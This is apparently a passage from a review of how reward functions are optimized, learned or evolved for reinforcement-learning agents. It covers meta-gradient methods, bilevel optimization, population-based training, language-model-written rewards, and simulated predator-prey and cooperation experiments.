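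Rewards are harder to optimize for a learner than for a planner, because they affect a learner's behaviour only through the updates it has already made. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, differentiated through all of these updates. Their agent kept a table of value estimates and chose actions with probabilities that varied smoothly with the estimates. After each lifetime, the program worked backwards from the last step. At each step, it calculated how a slightly different reward would have changed the estimates, and through them the agent's choices and fitness. It then adjusted the rewards and ran another lifetime.

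In the food-and-water world, this method took over 100 lifetimes and ran in minutes instead of hours. The reward it found was almost as good as the best one found by exhaustive search. But local optima were common in that world, and a lifetime with no fitness gives the program no slope to follow. When that happened, Dabney and Barto took a small random step away from the rewards that had produced that lifetime.

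Using the correct value function as the reward, an obvious shortcut, did worse than random negative rewards in a three-room grid with a single goal. The agent kept looping through high-value squares to collect their rewards instead of going to the goal. Using the same values as a potential for shaping rewards worked well, because the agent then lost reward whenever it moved back to a lower-value square.

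### The chain rule through one update

Zheng, Oh and Singh turned to learners that have a neural network for a policy and adjust it directly. Such a learner makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and α for the learning rate, one update is

θ′ = θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which θ must move to make that action more likely. G is the discounted sum of everything that followed, counting the designer's reward plus λ times a learned intrinsic reward. Let J be the designer's reward that the policy can expect. The effect of the intrinsic reward's parameters on J runs through the updated policy, so the chain rule gives

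dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

The designer's reward does not depend on η, so only the intrinsic part of G contributes to the last factor:

dθ′/dη = α × λ × d(intrinsic part of G)/dη × ∇ log π(a | s)

Suppose a monkey chooses between a fig tree, which gives a reward of 1, and a bare tree, which gives 0. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and picks the fig tree with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is a half when θ = 0. The intrinsic reward for the fig tree is η, currently 0, and we set α = 0.1 and λ = 1. If the monkey picks the fig tree at θ = 0, ∇ log π is 0.5. The update gives θ′ = 0.1 × (1 + η) × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.05η, so dθ′/dη = 0.05. J equals the chance of picking the fig tree, which rises by about 0.25 per unit of θ near θ = 0. So dJ/dη is about 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, and the program raises the intrinsic reward for the fig tree. If the monkey had picked the bare tree, the same calculation for that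 tree's intrinsic reward would give −0.0125.

The agent would have to act with its new policy to measure dJ/dθ′ properly. Zheng, Oh and Singh instead reuse the episode from the old policy and weight each action by how much more or less likely the new policy makes it. The reward function therefore improves during a single life without extra experience.

They added this method to a standard learner and trained it on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps each. It beat the plain learner on all 15, by more than 10% on nine. On all but two games, it also beat a learner that received a small constant bonus for staying alive. But the comparison with the plain learner favours the new method, because they tried up to 24 combinations of two new settings and plotted the best results, while the plain learner kept its default settings.

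The tests on simulated walking robots are fairer because they involved no tuning for individual tasks. The designer's reward was accumulated and delivered only every 20 steps. Adding the learned intrinsic reward improved performance on four of the five robots and worsened it on the fifth, a four-legged "ant". When the policy was trained on the intrinsic reward alone, three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The intrinsic reward therefore captured enough of the task to replace the designer's reward in training the policy.

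### Scoring a whole lifetime

The chain rule through one update credits a reward only for its effect on the next policy, but some behaviour brings benefits much later. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this matters, using a simulated room with three objects. Reaching any object ends the episode. At the start of each lifetime of 50 episodes, the program draws a fixed payoff for each object: between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C.

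An agent that always goes to C can expect 0.25 per episode, or 12.5 over its life. An agent that tries A once, then C, and then sticks with the better one gets an average of 0 in the first episode, 0.25 in the second and 0.396 in each of the other 48, about 19 in all. In the episode where it tries A, it gets 0.25 less on average than if it had gone to C, so a search that scored only that episode would steer agents away from A.

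Zheng and colleagues therefore counted the designer's reward over the agent's entire lifetime. Their reward function was a neural network with a memory, which took as input everything that had happened to the agent so far in its life. Every agent began life with a random policy, so only the reward function carried over from one life to the next. The program could not differentiate through the thousands of updates in a life, so it differentiated through five and added another network's estimate of the reward the rest of the life would bring. Sorg's end-of-path estimates serve the same purpose for a planner that looks only a short way ahead.

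In the room with three objects, the trained reward function first encouraged new agents to try A and C, then paid them for returning to the better one, and it penalized B throughout. The agents came close to a near-optimal strategy that the researchers had written by hand. Three other worlds produced different rewards:

- In a set of empty rooms with a hidden goal, the reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to keep going back to it.
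- In a room where the agent needed a key to open any box, the reward led agents to fetch the key. Agents that learned from the designer's reward alone never opened a box.
- In a world where A and C swapped payoffs every 250 episodes, the reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap. The agents' behaviour became more random just in time, and they adapted quickly.

Unlike in the 2010 foraging experiment, people supplied no feature for exploration. The network received only the raw history, but a reward for unvisited places still emerged. As in 2010, though, the researchers had designed the world so that exploring was useful.

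Removing the network's memory badly hurt its performance. Scoring by episode instead of by lifetime also made the rewards worse in the three worlds where an agent has to try objects out across episodes.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the reward function from the three-object room to agents unlike the ones in the search. Some had reversed controls, some could also move diagonally, and some were Q-learners, a different kind of learner from the one used in the search. The reward function helped all of them because it depends on where the agent arrives, not on which action took it there. Two methods that transfer a ready-made policy did badly with reversed controls. With unchanged controls, the better of the two beat the learned reward because its agents did not have to learn from scratch. An inherited reward therefore takes longer to help than an inherited skill, but it works across a wider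 range of bodies.

### Curiosity rewards written by hand

Zheng and colleagues also tested two hand-designed curiosity rewards. One rewards the agent for visiting places it has rarely been, and the other rewards it for events that its model fails to predict. In the empty rooms, both made agents explore but kept drawing them away from the goal after they had found it. Neither reward depends on whether anything worth finding remains, whereas the learned reward came from many lifetimes that each had only one goal.

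An agent rewarded for prediction error can also collect reward forever by watching something random, such as television static, because it stays unpredictable. Schmidhuber's reward for improving predictions avoids this in principle, because predictions of static stop improving.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, analyses another hand-written reward, empowerment, which measures how far the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. In a grid, a square with four open neighbours scores 2 bits, because the agent can choose among four outcomes. An agent that seeks empowerment keeps its options open, but it can do so by staying permanently in a small area with many squares within reach. Small changes to the formula can also ruin it. If the designer mistakenly rewards the link between the action and the present state, the agent can score highly by always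 turning left in one room and right in another, even if this achieves nothing. Belikov suggests combining objectives that have different faults and adding constraints such as limited energy, so that the agent cannot repeat one easy behaviour indefinitely.

### Solving for where learning ends

In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) assume that the learner eventually settles, which lets them avoid cutting the derivative short. They treat reward design as a bilevel problem, with one optimization inside another. The reward function contains the designer's true reward, an extra reward that the designer thinks might help, and a learned part. The outer search sets the weight of each. If the extra reward misleads the learner, the search can reduce its weight to zero.

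Once the learner has settled, its average update u is zero. A small change in η must then move θ by just enough to keep u at zero, which gives

dθ/dη = −(∂u/∂η) ÷ (∂u/∂θ)

For example, a learner whose update is u = η − 2θ settles at θ = η/2, and the formula gives the derivative of θ with respect to η as −1 ÷ −2 = 1/2. With many parameters, the division becomes a matrix calculation. The program does not need to store or retrace the path the learner took.

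But this derivative describes only the end of learning, so on its own it doesn't favour rewards that make learning faster. Gupta and colleagues compensate by penalizing a high discount factor in the learner, which favours rewards that arrive soon after the actions that earn them. Assuming that the learner has converged still suits a robot that trains for as long as necessary better than it suits an animal. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the best reward for a short life was nearly the opposite of the best one for a long life.

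Gupta and colleagues also extend Wiewiora's result to policy-gradient learners, for which potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. Many popular learners use a slightly wrong update formula because it needs less experience. Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function, which need not be potential-based, and a suitable discount factor can reproduce the updates of the correct formula.

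### Populations that learn while they evolve

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, evolved rewards on a much larger problem. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena, where two teams try to take each other's flags for five minutes. An agent takes thousands of actions in a game, so the final result is too rare a signal to learn from. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, computed from the points the game awards for events such as capturing a flag.

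In the inner loop, each agent learned to maximize its internal reward by playing with and against others of similar skill. The outer loop scored each agent by its team's probability of winning. Population-based training replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones and randomly altered the copies' internal rewards and learning settings.

The resulting agents won more often than strong human players on maps that neither had seen before. An agent that learned only from the final result learned nothing. One with hand-tuned rewards improved but levelled off below strong humans. It also trained by playing against itself, without a population, so the gap between it and the evolved agents does not show the effect of evolved rewards alone. The evolved agents' reflexes also helped them against people. They hit their targets 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans, but they still won more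 often after the researchers reduced their accuracy.

A copied agent keeps everything the original had learned. Bai and colleagues call this Lamarckian, after the theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired. Natural selection on drives does not work this way. Copying saves much training, but each internal reward then suits an agent that is already partly skilled, so the final rewards might not help a beginner. Copying also favours agents that improve quickly at first, since an agent that would have overtaken them later may be replaced before it can. One remedy is to judge agents by how fast they improve as well as by how well they play.

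### Language models that write rewards, and learned learning rules

In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes the reward function as computer code. The search repeats these steps:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and writes several candidate reward programs.
2. For each program, a learner trains on that reward, and the designer's fitness function scores the result.
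3. The search adds the best program and a report on its performance to the model's instructions, and the model writes a new batch.

The repetition matters because a program from the first batch may fail to run, and even one that runs can be far from optimal. Like Niekum's, this search uses variation and selection, but the variation comes from a model that is given the task instead of from random changes. Five rounds of 16 programs would need 80 complete training runs.

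Other researchers have searched for more than the reward function. Zheng and colleagues describe earlier work in which a program learned the discount factor or the whole formula that the learner maximizes. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues searched for the rule by which an agent updates its policy and its predictions. The discovered rule did better than existing rules on Atari games and did well on tests not used in the search. Such a rule can adapt to a task in more ways than a reward function can, but it blurs the distinction that a separate reward function keeps between what an agent is trying to get and how it learns to get it.

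### Cost, foresight and fit

The methods differ in how much of a reward's effect they take into account, and in whether a person can understand the result:

| Method | What varies | What the search takes into account | Readable by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niekum | Program | Whole lifetime | If the program is short |
| Dabney and Barto | Reward for each situation | Whole lifetime | Yes |
| Zheng, Oh and Singh | Neural network | Next update | No |
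| Zheng and colleagues | Neural network with memory | Five updates, plus an estimate of the rest of life | Only by testing what it pays for |
| Gupta and colleagues | Weights on given rewards, plus a learned part | End of learning | The weights are |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Reward for each scoring event | Games won at the current stage | Yes |
| *Eureka* | Program | One training run | Yes |

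Published settings allow a rough comparison of how much experience each method needs. In the food-and-water world, the exhaustive search takes 243 million steps to run each of its 3,240 candidates for a single life. The gradient method needed about 7 million, assuming that each of its 100 or so lives lasted 70,000 steps, like those in the tests. Taking the gradient through one update adds no steps to a run, since it uses experience the agent is already gathering, but trying 24 combinations of settings once each on a single Atari game takes 1.2 billion steps. The lifetime method used about 256 million steps for the three-object room, where no life lasts more than 500, so the search took at least half a million lives. That makes sense only if many later agents use the reward function.

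Every method here scores rewards with a particular learner, so each risks the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. The transfer to Q-learners in the three-object room is encouraging, but it is one test in a room of 25 squares. Gupta and colleagues' theorem gives reason to doubt such transfer, since a reward that corrects one learner's faulty updates could mislead a learner whose updates were already right. A reward that looks uninformative can also help a particular learner. Gupta and colleagues use a penalty of 1 at every step as an example of frequent feedback that gives no information about where the goal is, yet penalties of this kind made Q-learners faster in Sowerby's small worlds.

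How readable a reward function is depends mainly on what the designer allows the search to vary. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) makes readability a requirement of the search. One version restricts the reward to a small tree of conditions, such as whether the agent has the key, so a person can check each branch. An expert adapts these rewards to what the learner can currently do, but the expert has to know the best policy beforehand. Designers who don't know it can use methods that need less knowledge of the task, but the methods that need the least, such as networks trained by meta-gradient, also produce the rewards that are hardest to inspect.

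## Simulated populations that inherit and evolve their rewards

In the searches described so far, a program scores every reward function and keeps the best. Several researchers have imitated natural selection, which has no such scoring step, more directly by simulating populations of agents that are born, learn, reproduce and die. The agents inherit their rewards from their parents, so a reward function tends to become common if the agents that have it leave more surviving offspring.

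### An inherited evaluation

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Each agent inherited an action network, which chose what to do, and an evaluation network, which rated the results. During its life, the agent adjusted its action network according to these ratings, but its evaluation network stayed fixed. The evaluation network therefore worked as a reward function that only mutation and selection could change.

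Ackley and Littman compared populations that only evolved, only learned, or did both. Those that did both survived to the end of the simulation more often than the others. One would expect this, because learning lets agents acquire useful responses that selection has not built into the inherited action network. Evolution also ties the ratings to survival, and without it an agent may learn to do things that kill it.

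Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that a useful evaluation network was fairly easy to evolve in this simulation. The network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which agents reproduced and which died, so it only had to rate more of each above less. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether a useful evaluation could evolve from inputs that were harder to interpret.

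They built three abstract worlds with 16 states and four actions each. In the easiest, a state is a row of four binary digits, and each action flips one of them. A state with two 1s adds 1 to fitness, a state with three or four subtracts 1, and the others add nothing. An agent does best by alternating between states with one 1 and states with two, but it starts with no information that the number of 1s matters.

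In some of these simulations, the populations evolved evaluations accurate enough to steer learning towards fitter actions. Learners did not outperform agents with purely innate behaviour in every world. The successful evaluations tended to misrepresent fitness systematically, and these distortions often improved behaviour, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn. Singh and colleagues likewise found, by exhaustive search, that the best reward function was not the fitness-based one.

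Batali and Grundy also argue that some evaluation must be inborn. An animal could learn what to value, but it would need a second evaluation to guide that learning. If that were also learned, it would need a third, and so on until it reached an evaluation it had not learned.

### Rules for birth and death

The simulation by Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, follows the food, energy and reproduction of each agent. The agents are discs that push themselves around a walled, two-dimensional area and eat food items by touching them with their front. Their lives follow these rules:

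- A food item adds 1 unit of energy. Staying alive costs 0.001 units per step, and moving costs more the harder the agent pushes. One item therefore lasts about 1,000 steps at rest and about 300 at full power.
- The chance of dying at each step rises as energy falls. It also rises exponentially with age.
- The chance of having a child at each step rises with energy, up to a ceiling of 4 in 10,000.
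- A child has one parent. It starts life nearby with 40% of the parent's energy.
- The child inherits the parent's reward function with small random changes. It does not inherit anything the parent learned, and starts with a random neural network as its policy.

The reward at each step is

r = w_food × n + c × w_act × |a|

where n is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and |a| is how hard it is pushing. The constant c is 0.01, because the agent can move at every step but eats only occasionally. The two weights, w_food and w_act, are what evolves. Food gives an agent energy whatever its weights are, so w_food matters only because it affects whether the agent learns to look for food.

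The first 50 agents had weights close to 0. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for 10.24 million steps each, which gave 300 to 400 generations. By the end, nearly all agents in all five runs had a positive weight for food, and in most it was above 4. As a check, Kanagawa and Doya applied up to 1,000 successive mutations without selection. The weights then scattered in all directions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why all five runs ended with positive food weights.

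### Two answers for movement

In three runs, the weight for movement became slightly negative, which works like fatigue and saves energy. In the other two, it became strongly positive, so the agents found exertion rewarding in itself, although it burned energy.

Kanagawa and Doya had expected only the negative weight. They guess that a reward for movement helps newborn agents, which have not yet found food and would otherwise get no encouragement to move, but is a burden to adults that already know how to forage. This is plausible because an average agent lived 6,310 steps and updated its policy once every 1,024 steps, so it had only about six updates to learn from. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait agents likewise needed rewards suited to short lives. But Kanagawa and Doya did not test their guess, which they could have done by letting the weights change with age.

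They did change the food supply, with five runs in each world:

| World | Average life in steps | Food eaten per step | Weights that evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, so food is dense | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Food slightly positive, no trend for movement |
| Standard | 6,310 | 0.0010 | Food strongly positive, movement strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Large, so food is sparse | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Similar to standard, movement slightly lower |
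| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Almost no change from the start |
| Food cluster that moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Food similar to standard, movement mostly negative in all five runs |

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that plentiful food stops the evolution of rewards, because agents survive no matter what they find rewarding. Longer lives may be a second reason. Agents in the small world lived 19 times as long as those in the standard world, which probably meant fewer generations in the same number of steps, and so fewer chances for mutation and selection to change the weights.

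The world with a moving food cluster gives a cleaner comparison, because life there was about as hard as in the standard world. Kanagawa and Doya argue that moving food made agents rely more on learning, which favoured rewards that saved energy. But the evidence for a difference is modest. If each run had a 60% chance of ending with a negative weight for movement, the rate in the standard world (three of five), all five would do so about 8% of the time.

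Living also had to use little enough energy for agents to survive before they had learned anything. In a trial of ten populations, making movement use 50% more energy wiped out five within about a million steps, and doubling the energy wiped out all ten. Kanagawa and Doya chose a level at which no population in the trial died out.

### Poor food and poison

In further runs, Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food. The agents could tell it apart from the first, and it had its own weight in the reward function. This food was either poor, adding only 0.2 units of energy, or poisonous, taking energy away (0.4 units in one passage of the paper and 0.6 in another).

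The weight for normal food became strongly positive, as before, but the weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive. Disliking poor food might help an agent concentrate on better food, even though each poor item would do it some good. The weight for poison ended positive in most runs, so most populations survived while liking something that harmed them. Kanagawa and Doya compare the less important rewards to human preferences, which also vary widely.

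Selection may have been too weak to settle these weights, although the energy lost to poison was not trivial. The world could hold 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, and an agent that ate them in that proportion would lose 13% to 20% of the energy it gained from normal food. Agents may also have died too young for the weights to matter. A weight can affect survival only by changing what the agent learns to do, and an agent that dies after a handful of updates may never learn to treat the two foods differently. In that case selection would not favor a distaste for poison over a taste for it.

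### Fear of predators

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, extended the simulation to two species, predators and prey, whose rewards evolve together. Unlike poison, which stays in place, predators chase their prey. They eat prey by touching them and gain 60% of the victim's energy. Prey need 20 to 30 units of energy before they are likely to reproduce, while predators need 240 to 260, which takes a few dozen kills.

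Each species now has four weights:

r = w_eat × n + 0.01 × w_act × f + 0.1 × w_prey × s_prey + 0.1 × w_pred × s_pred

Here f is the agent's push as a fraction of the maximum. The terms s_prey and s_pred measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 when none is in range to 1 on contact. For a prey agent, a negative w_pred works like fear. With a weight of −20, for example, a predator at a closeness of 0.5 lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 at every step. A positive w_prey rewards the agent for being near other prey, which Kanagawa and Doya call a social reward.

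They ran this simulation five times, again for 10.24 million steps. Prey went through 473 to 501 generations and predators through 47 to 59. In every run, both species evolved a positive weight for eating and prey evolved a positive weight for moving.

In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a negative reward weight for seeing a predator, as one would expect. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight, so seeing predators was rewarding. Prey in those two runs also evolved a strong liking for one another's company. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have made it less necessary for each individual to avoid predators.

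The predators' rewards suited those of the prey. In most runs, predators evolved a reward for seeing prey, but in the two runs where prey were rewarded for seeing predators, the predators' reward for seeing prey stayed near zero. Predators have less need for this reward when prey approach them.

### Two ways of life in one population

Different rewards also coexisted within single runs. In one run, Kanagawa and Doya traced the family tree of all the prey and found that it split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. To see whether the lineages behaved differently, they measured group size, the share of prey that were alone, and how sharply prey turned when a predator was close.

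| | First lineage | Second lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of a predator | Mostly rewarding | Mostly aversive |
| Company of other prey | More rewarding | Mostly aversive |
| Groups | Larger | Smaller, with more prey alone |
| Turning away from a nearby predator | Weaker | Stronger |

The first lineage relied on grouping and the second on solitary escape. They coexisted for several million steps, with nearly 50 generations per million steps, but the second overtook the first between 8 and 9 million steps. Kanagawa and Doya describe the two both as coexisting and as one later replacing the other. The simulation ended soon afterwards, so it is hard to say whether the mixture was stable or one lineage was slowly replacing the other. Family trees from the other runs also contained some prey with positive weights for seeing predators and some with negative weights, in different proportions, so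 the split is less likely to be a peculiarity of one run.

The measurements show that the lineages behaved as their rewards would suggest, but not that grouping protected the prey. To show that, Kanagawa and Doya would have to compare how often predators caught grouped and solitary prey in the same conditions.

### Better hunters and richer worlds

Kanagawa and Doya varied how easily predators could catch prey by giving them narrower or wider mouths. In separate runs they changed how fast food for the prey grew back. They kept five runs for each condition and discarded runs in which a species died out:

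| Condition | Runs kept, out of runs tried | Average number of prey | Average number of predators | Prey's rewards, compared with the standard world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mouths | 5 of 5 | 398 | 23.5 | Less fear, less social reward |
| Standard | 5 of 5 | 349 | 23.1 | – |
| Wide mouths | 5 of 6 | 331 | 22.2 | More fear, more social reward |
| Less food | 5 of 6 | 375 | 18.5 | Similar fear, more dislike of company |
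| More food | 5 of 13 | 342 | 25.4 | Less fear, with most prey rewarded by the sight of predators |

Prey that faced stronger predators had stronger fear and a stronger liking for company. Scarce food made more prey prefer to be alone, presumably because companions compete for the same food. Extra food increased the number of predators and reduced the number of prey.

The result for the richest world is the least secure because Kanagawa and Doya kept only five of its 13 runs, those in which the population survived. If prey with some kinds of reward were more likely to go extinct, these runs would be a biased sample of what evolves in such a world.

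Predators with wide mouths evolved, on average, a negative reward weight for eating, even though it was their only source of energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept predators from eating all the prey. In the run where wide-mouthed predators died out, they had evolved strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey shortly before the prey population crashed. But a predator that holds back leaves more prey for its rivals, which makes it hard for restraint to spread by individual selection. A simpler possibility is that selection puts less pressure on the reward for eating, because predators eat whatever touches their mouths and one with a wide mouth can feed without wanting to.

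### Why no fear of pitfalls evolved

To test whether danger alone is enough to produce fear, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. An agent lost 10 units of energy when it fell into one, which could be critical, though some agents survived three or four falls. Populations survived in five of the seven runs, and in all five the reward weight for seeing a pitfall became positive. The agents also evolved an aversion to one another.

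Kanagawa and Doya think the agents came to like pitfalls because food collected around them. Agents died or lost energy near the pits, so food there tended to remain uneaten. Agents that approached took a risk but found more to eat. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that hunting by an active, lethal predator is important for the evolution of fear.

The experiment does not show which feature of a predator matters. Unlike predators, pitfalls do not move, do not always kill, do not multiply after a catch, and have food around them. Any of these differences could explain the result. Keeping food away from the pits would separate the effect of food from the rest.

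The result also seems to fit Samuelson and Swinkels's argument that animals need inborn fear mainly of dangers that kill without warning, but that argument assumes that animals learn from harm they survive, as a person does after a mushroom makes them ill. These agents received no penalty for losing energy, so they could learn from a fall only indirectly, through its effect on their later rewards. An agent with an inherited sense of pain might learn to avoid pits without an inborn fear of the sight of them.

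### Rewards for other agents' gains

Prey that evolved a reward for company may each have benefited from grouping. A reward for helping others is harder to explain, because helping leaves the helper worse off while everyone else benefits. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied how such a reward could evolve in two video games for five players. Each player earns its individual score by collecting apples.

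In the first game, Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted pool some distance away, and cleaning earns no reward. In the second, Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so players ruin the orchard if they quickly pick everything. In both games, the group does worse over time if each player does what is best for itself in the short run.

Each agent's reward was its own apples plus the output of a small neural network, which took in how much every player had recently earned. The weights of this network evolved by population-based training, the method that Jaderberg and colleagues used for Capture the Flag, while the agents learned to play. The results depended on how selection worked:

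| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| No reward network | No apples in Cleanup, about 400 for the group in Harvest |
| Own reward network, random partners | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Own reward network, cooperative agents play together | Very good in both |
| One shared reward network for all five players, random partners | Very good in both |

The second arrangement fails because an agent whose reward makes it clean scores less than its partners, so selection removes that reward. For example, suppose one agent cleans for a while and five players, including the cleaner, get 2 more apples each. If the cleaner could have picked 3 apples in that time, the group gains 10 − 3 = 7 apples, but the cleaner ends up 1 apple worse off than if nobody had cleaned.

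In the last arrangement, Wang and colleagues scored a reward network by the total earned by all five players who shared it, so a network that made its players clean was credited with the whole gain of 7. Individual success still decided which policies survived, but each policy learned from a reward that had evolved to benefit the group.

Grouping cooperative agents together was not enough. Agents that played with similar partners but had no reward network did as badly as the baseline. Even with the right partners, agents needed a reward that made them attend to other players' earnings.

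The evolved networks differed between the games, so the best balance between a player's own gains and others' depended on the problem. Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup network as simply making other players' earnings rewarding. Harvest seemed to need a more complex response, perhaps because players also had to keep others from taking too much.

Wang and colleagues had to build in the conditions that favored altruism. They defined the score for the group, made all five players share a network, and let every player observe exactly what the others earned. The result shows that group selection of this kind can produce rewards for helping, but not that animals have met these conditions.

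### A target that moves

Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that is best for a given agent in a given range of environments. In a population, the other agents are part of that environment, and they are learning and evolving too. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if only one agent learns, the others' policies stay fixed and the optimal reward function has a clear definition. If all of them learn, a behaviour that raised fitness last generation may lower it now, so the optimal rewards keep changing as the population evolves.

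How far behind they fall depends on how fast the target moves. Suppose predators are improving, so the best strength of fear for their prey rises by 1 unit per generation, and selection closes a tenth of the gap between the prey's actual fear and the best level each generation. The gap grows until a tenth of it equals 1, so the prey end up about 10 units behind and stay there. If the predators stop improving, the prey gradually catch up.

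In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, the populations of prey and predators rose and fell in cycles of about a million steps, during which prey passed through nearly 50 generations and predators only about five. The prey's rewards therefore had many more chances to adjust to the predators than the predators' rewards had to adjust to the prey. The predators' rewards probably lagged further behind, although Kanagawa and Doya did not measure the lag in either species.

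Abrantes and colleagues propose to avoid the problem with a reward that stays tied to fitness whatever the other agents do. At each step, an agent's reward is the sum, over all living agents including itself, of the proportion of its genes that each one shares. For example, an agent with 32 genes and two living children that each share 16 of them receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, if it shares no genes with any other agent. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, discounted over time.

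Agents trained with this reward first learned to attack everyone, then to recognise their relatives and spare them. In the end, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives eat them, which passed on their food. Populations trained this way grew larger than those trained by a standard evolutionary algorithm. When the two kinds of population shared a world, the ones trained with this reward quickly drove the others extinct.

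This does not solve the animal's problem, as Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge, because the reward comes from outside the agent and is possible only in a simulation. No animal can count every copy of its genes. Trained policies also carried over from one simulated generation to the next, so the agents did not have to relearn everything in each life. The progression from attacking everyone to feeding younger relatives came from a version of the reward that the researchers had modified to give more frequent feedback. A reward that follows fitness exactly may still be too sparse for a learner with one short life, which is Robson's explanation for why animals like food as well as offspring.

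### Passing on what a parent learned

Another way to reduce the lag is to let experience alter the rewards before parents pass them on. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates creatures called Ents that eat plants, exchange goods and reproduce in a three-dimensional landscape. An Ent inherits from its mother a coefficient for each component of its reward and an expectation of how much reward that component will bring over time. When it becomes a mother, it passes on versions of both, updated from its own experience.

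Bailey tested whether populations could respond when their surroundings changed. Without anyone adjusting their rewards from outside, the populations gave up a harmful behaviour that their reward function had at first encouraged, strengthened a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new objects that Bailey added.

The populations adapted their goals as well as their behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learner can find a new way to earn its existing rewards, but if those rewards have become harmful, better learning does more harm. Bailey does not claim that the updates find the best possible rewards, and does not give the population an explicit measure of success to optimize.

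This kind of inheritance can work faster than natural selection because a parent's experience changes its child's reward directly, without a helpful mutation having to spread first. But genes do not normally record what a parent has found rewarding, so Bailey's Ents are a better model of values that children learn from their parents' culture than of inborn drives. The designer also still chooses the rule for updating rewards, so the question of where goals come from now applies to that rule.

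### Which changes recur from run to run

A drive can also influence behaviour without providing any reward. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved controllers for two simulated e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The robots had to find a feeding area that they could detect only by driving over it. Selection favoured pairs that spent more time there.

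In one version of the controller, three behaviours competed for control of the wheels through a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that some researchers think select between actions. Two of the behaviours, exploring and avoiding obstacles, were built in. The third was a neural network that evolved. Weights determined how much inputs such as hunger, fear and the presence of an obstacle raised or lowered a behaviour's priority. The system's 17 settings evolved along with the network, starting from values that Montes-Gonzalez had set by hand. The robots did not learn from a reward, so these weights are drives only in the sense of built-in priorities.

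Montes-Gonzalez repeated the evolution three times:

| Effect | Set by hand | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on avoiding | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Obstacle on the evolved network | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Hunger on exploring | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| Network's request for control on avoiding | 0 | 0.53 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The first three changes went in the same direction in every run, and each reduced the influence of the built-in behaviours or the obstacle signal that hindered the network. The fourth changed sign between runs, and the settings for simulated dopamine moved substantially in only one run. Montes-Gonzalez thinks the built-in behaviours interfered because the avoidance reflex treated the other robot as an obstacle when the two should have shared the feeding area.

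Agreement between three runs is weak evidence on its own. A setting that drifted at random would move in the same direction in all three runs a quarter of the time, so about four of the 17 would agree by chance. The three changes are worth taking seriously mainly because they all shifted control the same way, and because robots with no built-in behaviours performed best. Those robots spent 59% of their time on food, on average over three runs, compared with 36% for the robots with evolved priorities.

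Those better robots also showed that populations with different strategies can perform equally well until conditions change. All three runs scored between 57% and 60%. In the first, a robot signalled to its partner when it was on food. In the second, it signalled almost constantly away from food and occasionally interrupted the signal on food. In the third, it did not signal. When Montes-Gonzalez tested the same robots in a larger arena, the first strategy lost only 5% of its performance, the second 23% and the third 36%.

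### What a simulated history can tell us

Simulations like these can show that a reward is sufficient for a kind of behaviour, and that a set of rules is sufficient to produce the reward. For example, rules for energy, birth and death alone can lead a population to evolve a liking for food. The simulations cannot show that the reward or the rules are necessary, because others might work as well. Their populations can also evolve only the rewards that the reward formula allows. Kanagawa and Doya's prey could evolve a fear of the sight of predators because the formula contained a weight for it, but they could not evolve a fear of the smell of predators or of open ground.

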